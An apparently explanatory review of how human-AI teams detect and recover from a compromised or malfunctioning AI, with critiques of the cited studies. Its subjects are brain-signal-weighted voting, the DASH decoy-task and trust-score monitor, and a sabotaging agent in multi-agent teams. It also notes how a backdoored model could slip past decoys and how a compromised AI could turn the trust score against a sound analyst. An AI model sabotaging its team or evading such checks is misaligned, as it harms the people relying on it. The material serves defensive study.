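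A second AI may be less independent than it seems, because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. A model that usually agrees with the clinician also adds little independent information. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that no single model can be best both at earning people's trust by agreeing with them and at making up for their weaknesses. It proposes switching between two specialised models depending on the case, and reports that teams perform better this way than with one model. If the switch fails, however, it could select the model that tends to agree just when the person is wrong.

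Switching the model off and returning to unaided work completely stops its errors from spreading to clinicians. In the simple team-accuracy formula, this improves accuracy as soon as the model becomes less accurate than the person. But the hospital must know when that has happened, and its clinicians must still be able to do the job unaided.

Staff who take over from a failed AI must also have enough time to do the work. In the Swedish screening trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If a clinic cut its reading staff by the same share and then had to switch the AI off, each remaining radiologist would have about 79% more to read. To keep unaided reading usable as a fallback, the clinic would have to pay for spare capacity and regular practice without the AI, which would use up part of the saving that justified the AI.

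### Weighting the members

Larger teams can limit the influence of a failed member by combining everyone's answers. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested this in teams made up only of AI agents, which had to rank items by their usefulness for survival. One agent had instructions to sabotage the ranking, but it did little damage, probably because the others' views diluted its own. The same habit of compromise also diluted the views of real experts, which is a drawback of weighting all members equally.

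Voting fails if one faulty machine misleads most of the voters. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tried to avoid this by using brain signals recorded before people answered. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a simulated drone and had about two and a half seconds to decide whether an object on the ground was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's assessment, which was sometimes wrong. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity, and the researchers trained a classifier on each person's recordings. They used the classifier's output as that person's vote, weighted by its confidence.

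The researchers simulated teams by combining the individual recordings into every possible group of two, four, six or eight people. The table shows the results for groups of eight in the harder, dimly lit condition.

| How the group decided | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy over all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
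| Brain signals only | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Brain signals and stated confidence | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Most accurate member of the group | 82.6% | 91.0% |

Majority voting did not help when the AI was wrong because the average person was right only 43.5% of the time. Using brain signals recovered much of the lost accuracy, perhaps because the signals reflected what people had seen before the AI's opinion changed their decision. The researchers had predicted that this method would beat the best individual, but it did much worse. However, a real team may not know in advance who its best member is.

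The paper's 11.7 million simulated decisions all come from the same 17 people, so the sample is much smaller than that number suggests. The accuracies also imply that the AI was wrong in about 17% of trials, or roughly 25 of the 150 in dim light. Recombining the same answers cannot show how other people would respond, so the very small p-values mean little. The paper's description suggests that the final classifier was tested on some of the trials it was trained on, which would make it look better than it would be on new ones.

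The follow-up, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), compared a fast but less accurate AI with a slow but more accurate one. When the fast AI was wrong, individuals were right 50.2% of the time, and adding brain signals raised the accuracy of eight-person groups from 74.1% to 81.8%. When the slow AI was wrong, individuals were right 61.1% of the time. Adding brain signals raised the accuracy of four-person groups from 85.9% to 92.8%, but eight-person groups reached 100% without them.

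People may resist a wrong suggestion better if they have had time to look for themselves. But the two AIs differed in both speed and accuracy, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and accuracy. The follow-up reports the same number of participants as the first paper, with the same ages and sexes, so it may not be an independent test. It again used simulated teams.

Every operator would need an electrode cap and a session to calibrate the classifier. The team would also depend on the classifier, a second learned component that could degrade too. Delaying the AI's answer would be much easier to test.

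### Decoy tasks and replacements

Weighting limits the damage a compromised member can do but leaves that member in place. Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, simulated a team that tests its members and repairs or replaces those that fail. Ground vehicles photograph objects, an AI agent classifies them, and a human analyst helps when the AI is too uncertain. A command centre mixes in decoy tasks whose answers it already knows. It sends vehicles to photograph planted objects, gives the AI false detections, and shows the analyst images that someone has already checked.

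The command centre also keeps a trust score for each member:

trust = (C + 10)/(N + 10) · e^(−0.001t),

where N is the number of tasks the member has done, C is the number on which its answer matched the others', and t is time. If the score drops below 0.3, the member gets a decoy task. Passing resets the score to 1. If the member fails, the command centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst, and a standby takes over in the meantime.

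According to the paper's abstract, DASH sustained about 80% mission success under heavy attack, eight times the baseline. In the detailed results, success was over 80% when members were easiest to compromise but attacks came at a moderate rate, compared with about 10% for a team without defences. At the highest attack rate, DASH's success was lower, given as about 70% in one place and 60% in another, while the undefended team's was below 10%.

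The decoys account for only part of DASH's advantage. A team with the same information sharing and repairs, but no decoys, completed about 60% of missions when members were easiest to compromise. DASH cost 20% to 30% more to run than the other designs, and about 50% more when members were easiest to compromise.

The trust score could react slowly to a member that performs well at first and then starts failing. If each task counts as one time step, a member that matched the others on 100 tasks and then got everything wrong would make about 170 errors before its score fell below 0.3. Regular decoys would catch it sooner, but they would probably not catch a model with a backdoor unless a decoy happened to contain the trigger.

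The score can also harm sound members. When the AI and the analyst disagree, both their trust scores fall, and members with lower scores receive full information less often. A compromised AI could therefore cause the command centre to withhold information from a sound analyst, who would then perform worse, making the safeguard itself a new cause of mutual failure.

DASH has been tested only in simulation, with a simulated analyst. Wan and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise the command centre, on which the whole defence depends. They also chose the odds of a successful attack, which in the main simulations were 30% for a vehicle, 10% for the AI and 5% for the analyst.

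A heart clinic could use a simpler version by testing the model every morning on ten recordings of known murmurs. If a malfunction made the model miss half of all murmurs, the test would almost certainly reveal it. If the model missed only one in 100, it would still detect all ten about 90% of the time. The clinic would need a supply of varied recordings and would have to keep them out of patients' files.

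### Trusting a repaired machine

Wan and colleagues' software can reset a trust score to 1 instantly, but people's trust recovers more slowly. In the bird experiment, the attacker's choice of images to target still affected how often people agreed with the model after the attack stopped. With the amounts in Guo and Yang's illustration, a person who began with a trust of 0.60 and saw ten failures in a row would need 38 successes to return to that level. Clinicians who seldom learn whether the model was right might take far longer to regain trust.

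Some of this caution is sensible, because a repair may not have worked. The hospital could first run the repaired model with its answers hidden from clinicians and compare them with ultrasound results. Suppose it wants to accept a model that detects 90% of murmurs and reject one that detects 80%. Testing on roughly 80 patients with confirmed murmurs would give the better model about a four-in-five chance of passing and the worse one about a one-in-20 chance. If one patient in ten has a murmur, the test would take about 800 patients, and clinicians would have to examine all of them without the model's help.

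The hospital could then show clinicians these results and explain what had failed. Clinicians who know that a particular software update caused the missed murmurs have a reason to disregard the errors from that period, which they would lack if they were told only that the model was "fixed." They could also check some of the recordings themselves.

No trial described here tested this procedure after a real malfunction. The closest evidence is Srinivasan and Thomason's test of supporting explanations. Such explanations would do harm if the repair had failed or an attacker still controlled the model, so the evidence that the model works again should come from a source that neither the model nor the attacker can alter. The clinicians' renewed trust will depend on that source being sound.
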